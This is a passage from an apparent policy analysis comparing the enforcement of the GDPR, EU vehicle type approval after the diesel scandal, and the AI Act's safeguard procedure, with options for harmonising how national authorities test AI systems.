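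Simple cases have a 12-month limit. If the authorities cannot agree on the scope of an investigation that began with a complaint, the lead authority must ask the Board for an urgent binding decision. This makes it harder to investigate only the easy part of a complaint.

A step taken after these deadlines is still legally valid. However, a court can consider the missed deadline when a complainant sues the authority for failing to act, and the delay may allow another authority to take a provisional measure in its own country.

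The new GDPR procedure covers only cross-border cases opened or lodged after 2 April 2027, almost nine years after the GDPR began to apply, so nobody can yet measure its effect. The AI Act has neither a lead authority for national cases nor a comparable timetable for discussing them. For example, an authority that finds a fault in recruitment software does not have to show a draft decision to authorities in other Member States before it orders the company to act.

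### Vehicle approval before and after the diesel scandal

Vehicle approval is closer to AI testing, because the authorities check a product against technical requirements. Before selling a new vehicle model, a manufacturer needs type approval from one national authority, and that approval is valid throughout the EU. Manufacturers could choose where to apply, but all authorities had to use the same legally prescribed emissions test.

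In September 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars to recognise the laboratory test and reduce emissions only while it lasted. The cars had passed the common European test, so its results were uniform but misleading. More agreement between the authorities would not have exposed the software, but a different test, carried out on the road, could.

Checks after approval were weak as well. In its 2016 reform proposal, the European Commission reported a consultation in which 47% of respondents called the existing rules on market surveillance ineffective and 2.9% called them effective. These figures are based on only about 40 relevant responses, so they are indicative at best.

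Regulation (EU) 2018/858 has applied since 1 September 2020 and added central checks to the national system:

| | Old framework | New regulation |
|---|---|---|
| National tests of vehicles on the market | No minimum number | One for every 40,000 new registrations in the previous year, and at least five |
| Tests by the Commission | No duty to test | Compulsory, at the Commission's expense |
| Fines imposed by the Commission | None | Up to €30,000 per non-compliant vehicle |

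A country that registers 400,000 vehicles must therefore carry out ten tests the following year, and one that registers 60,000 must carry out five. Either country can arrange for another country's authority to do the tests, or pay the Commission to do some of them. This partly answers the objection about capacity, because a small authority can meet the requirement without its own laboratory.

The national authorities also meet in a forum meant to harmonise their interpretations and practices. According to the European Parliament, they must submit their planned checks to the forum every year, and it examines the findings of peer reviews and of the Commission's evaluations.

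The Commission's Joint Research Centre runs its tests, as the centre's *Vehicle Safety Market Surveillance Yearly Report* explains. In 2023 the centre found no violations in its standard laboratory and on-road emissions tests, according to its *European Market Surveillance of Pollutant Emissions from Internal Combustion Engine Vehicles*. This is encouraging but does not prove that the central checks worked, because the EU had also introduced on-road tests for approval from 2017, and manufacturers had seen what the scandal cost Volkswagen. The result concerns vehicles' compliance, so national authorities could still differ in how well they test.

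A minimum number of AI tests would be easier to legislate than a common testing method, and the Commission could easily check whether a country had met the minimum. But authorities could still choose the simplest products to test. A central tester would add a second opinion if it did more than repeat the national test.

### The AI Act's safeguard procedure, step by step

The AI Act already obliges Member States to accept a common decision in some disputes. Under Articles 79 to 81, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, a case proceeds as follows:

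1. Evaluation. An authority suspects that an AI system presents a risk and evaluates it.
2. Order. If the system fails, the authority orders the company to act. If the problem extends beyond the country, the authority informs the Commission and the other Member States of its results and its order.
3. National restriction. If the company does not do enough, the authority provisionally restricts the system in its own market. Its notification to the Commission and the other Member States includes the company's arguments.
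4. Objections. The other authorities and the Commission have three months to object. If nobody does, the law treats the measure as justified, and the other authorities must restrict the system too.
5. Commission review. If an authority objects, or the Commission considers the measure contrary to EU law, the Commission consults the authority and the company and evaluates the measure. It must decide within six months of the notification.
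6. Outcome. If the Commission finds the measure justified, all Member States must restrict the system. If not, the first country must lift its measure. If the fault lies in a harmonised standard, the Commission also starts the procedure for challenging that standard.

For practices that the Act prohibits, the period for objections is 30 days and the Commission has 60 days to decide. AI in products such as medical devices follows the procedure in its sector's law if that law offers equivalent protection.

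Example (the case is invented):

Suppose Authority B, which compares qualified men and women, withdraws a CV-ranking tool and notifies the other authorities on 1 March 2028. Authority A compares all applicants and has therefore passed the same tool. It objects on 1 June, the last possible day. The Commission then has until 1 September to decide, and it will struggle to do so without saying whether Authority B's fairness measure was suitable for this tool.

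A decision on one AI tool would bind the Member States only for that tool, but officials would probably consult it in similar cases. A few well-reasoned decisions could therefore align testing methods more than a general guideline would.

The procedure has three weaknesses as a way to make testing uniform. It starts only when an authority finds a fault, so passing a product too leniently does not by itself trigger a Commission review. If the company corrects its product after step 2, the dispute over methods remains unsettled. Finally, an authority may stay silent in step 4 only because it has no staff to examine the case. If all the others did so, all 27 countries would restrict the product without a second authority having checked the first one's test.

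### Options between guidance and a full mandate

The EU could combine the safeguard procedure with narrower obligations. The options differ in cost and in which cause of divergence they would remove.

| Option | Legal basis for AI | Main cost | Cause of divergence it would remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common specifications | Article 41, under strict conditions | Scarce technical experts; possible double work for companies | Different measures and limits |
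| Comply or explain | None for authorities; needs a change in the law | Little staff time | Guidance that authorities overlook or silently ignore |
| Peer review | Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, for authorities that wish to take part | Officials' time and travel | Different working habits and skills |
| Compulsory proficiency tests | None; voluntary rounds are possible | Test systems, secret data and staff time | Errors in carrying out a test, once officials correct them |
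| Transfer of cases to the AI Office | Article 75 for some systems; more would need a change in the law | More staff in Brussels; less local knowledge | Differences between national authorities |
| Safeguard procedure | Articles 79 to 81 | Months of uncertainty for the company; Commission staff | Conflicting decisions on one product |

Common specifications are the only option in the table that could fix a measure or limit in advance for many products. Recent negotiations on other product laws suggest that legislators are cautious about them. Ashton describes a June 2026 deal that lets the Commission adopt common specifications without first requesting a standard, but only as a last resort. The Commission must report which alternatives failed, and the power expires after 48 months. Industry groups had opposed the original proposals because they want to keep the present system, in which companies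 lead the drafting of standards.

A comply-or-explain duty would take few resources, but it needs a guideline that specifies a test. Until the Commission writes one, authorities could truthfully report full compliance and still test differently. Peer review avoids this problem because a visiting official can watch how colleagues select data and record errors. However, the authorities that most need a review can currently decline to take part.

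Compulsory proficiency tests would produce the best evidence of whether authorities agree.

Example (all figures are invented):

If one authority from each Member State assigned three officials to a test round for ten working days, the round would take 810 days of staff time, or about four years of one person's work. In return, each authority would learn whether it had found the known fault.

A proficiency-testing round would not by itself correct poor testing, so legislators would have to decide whether a poor score leads to training, a repeat test or a temporary duty to use another authority's laboratory. Heavy penalties would give officials a reason to prepare specially for the round, as chemists sometimes do for theirs.

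Transferring cases to the AI Office would remove differences between national authorities most completely, but only for the systems transferred. The Office can recover its enforcement costs from companies that break the rules and can borrow national experts if their authorities agree. It would still need enough of its own staff to direct the work.

Legislators would also have to decide which cases to transfer. A proposal of 11 November 2026 on consumer law offers one model. According to National Law Review's *The Commission’s Consumer Package*, the Commission could investigate large companies whose infringements affect consumers in at least two-thirds of the Member States, representing two-thirds of the EU's population. National authorities could then no longer act on the same case. If the EU applied this threshold to AI, the Commission could investigate a recruitment tool only if it caused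 harm in at least 18 countries, and most cases involving a few neighbouring countries would stay with national authorities.

The Commission has also raised the idea of a broader transfer to an EU market surveillance authority, which France has called for. The business associations Orgalim and BusinessEurope support such an authority but do not want it to take over all national work. A draft product law included centralised enforcement and a market surveillance fee, according to Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026). The draft mainly targets illegal imports, but it could affect AI because the AI Act relies on the general rules for market surveillance.

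The EU could hold voluntary proficiency rounds before choosing among these options. If authorities disagreed only when each used its own measure, a common specification would be the most direct remedy. If they still disagreed when using the same measure and data, peer review and training would be more useful. If some authorities could not run the test, the EU could let them delegate it, as the vehicle regulation does.
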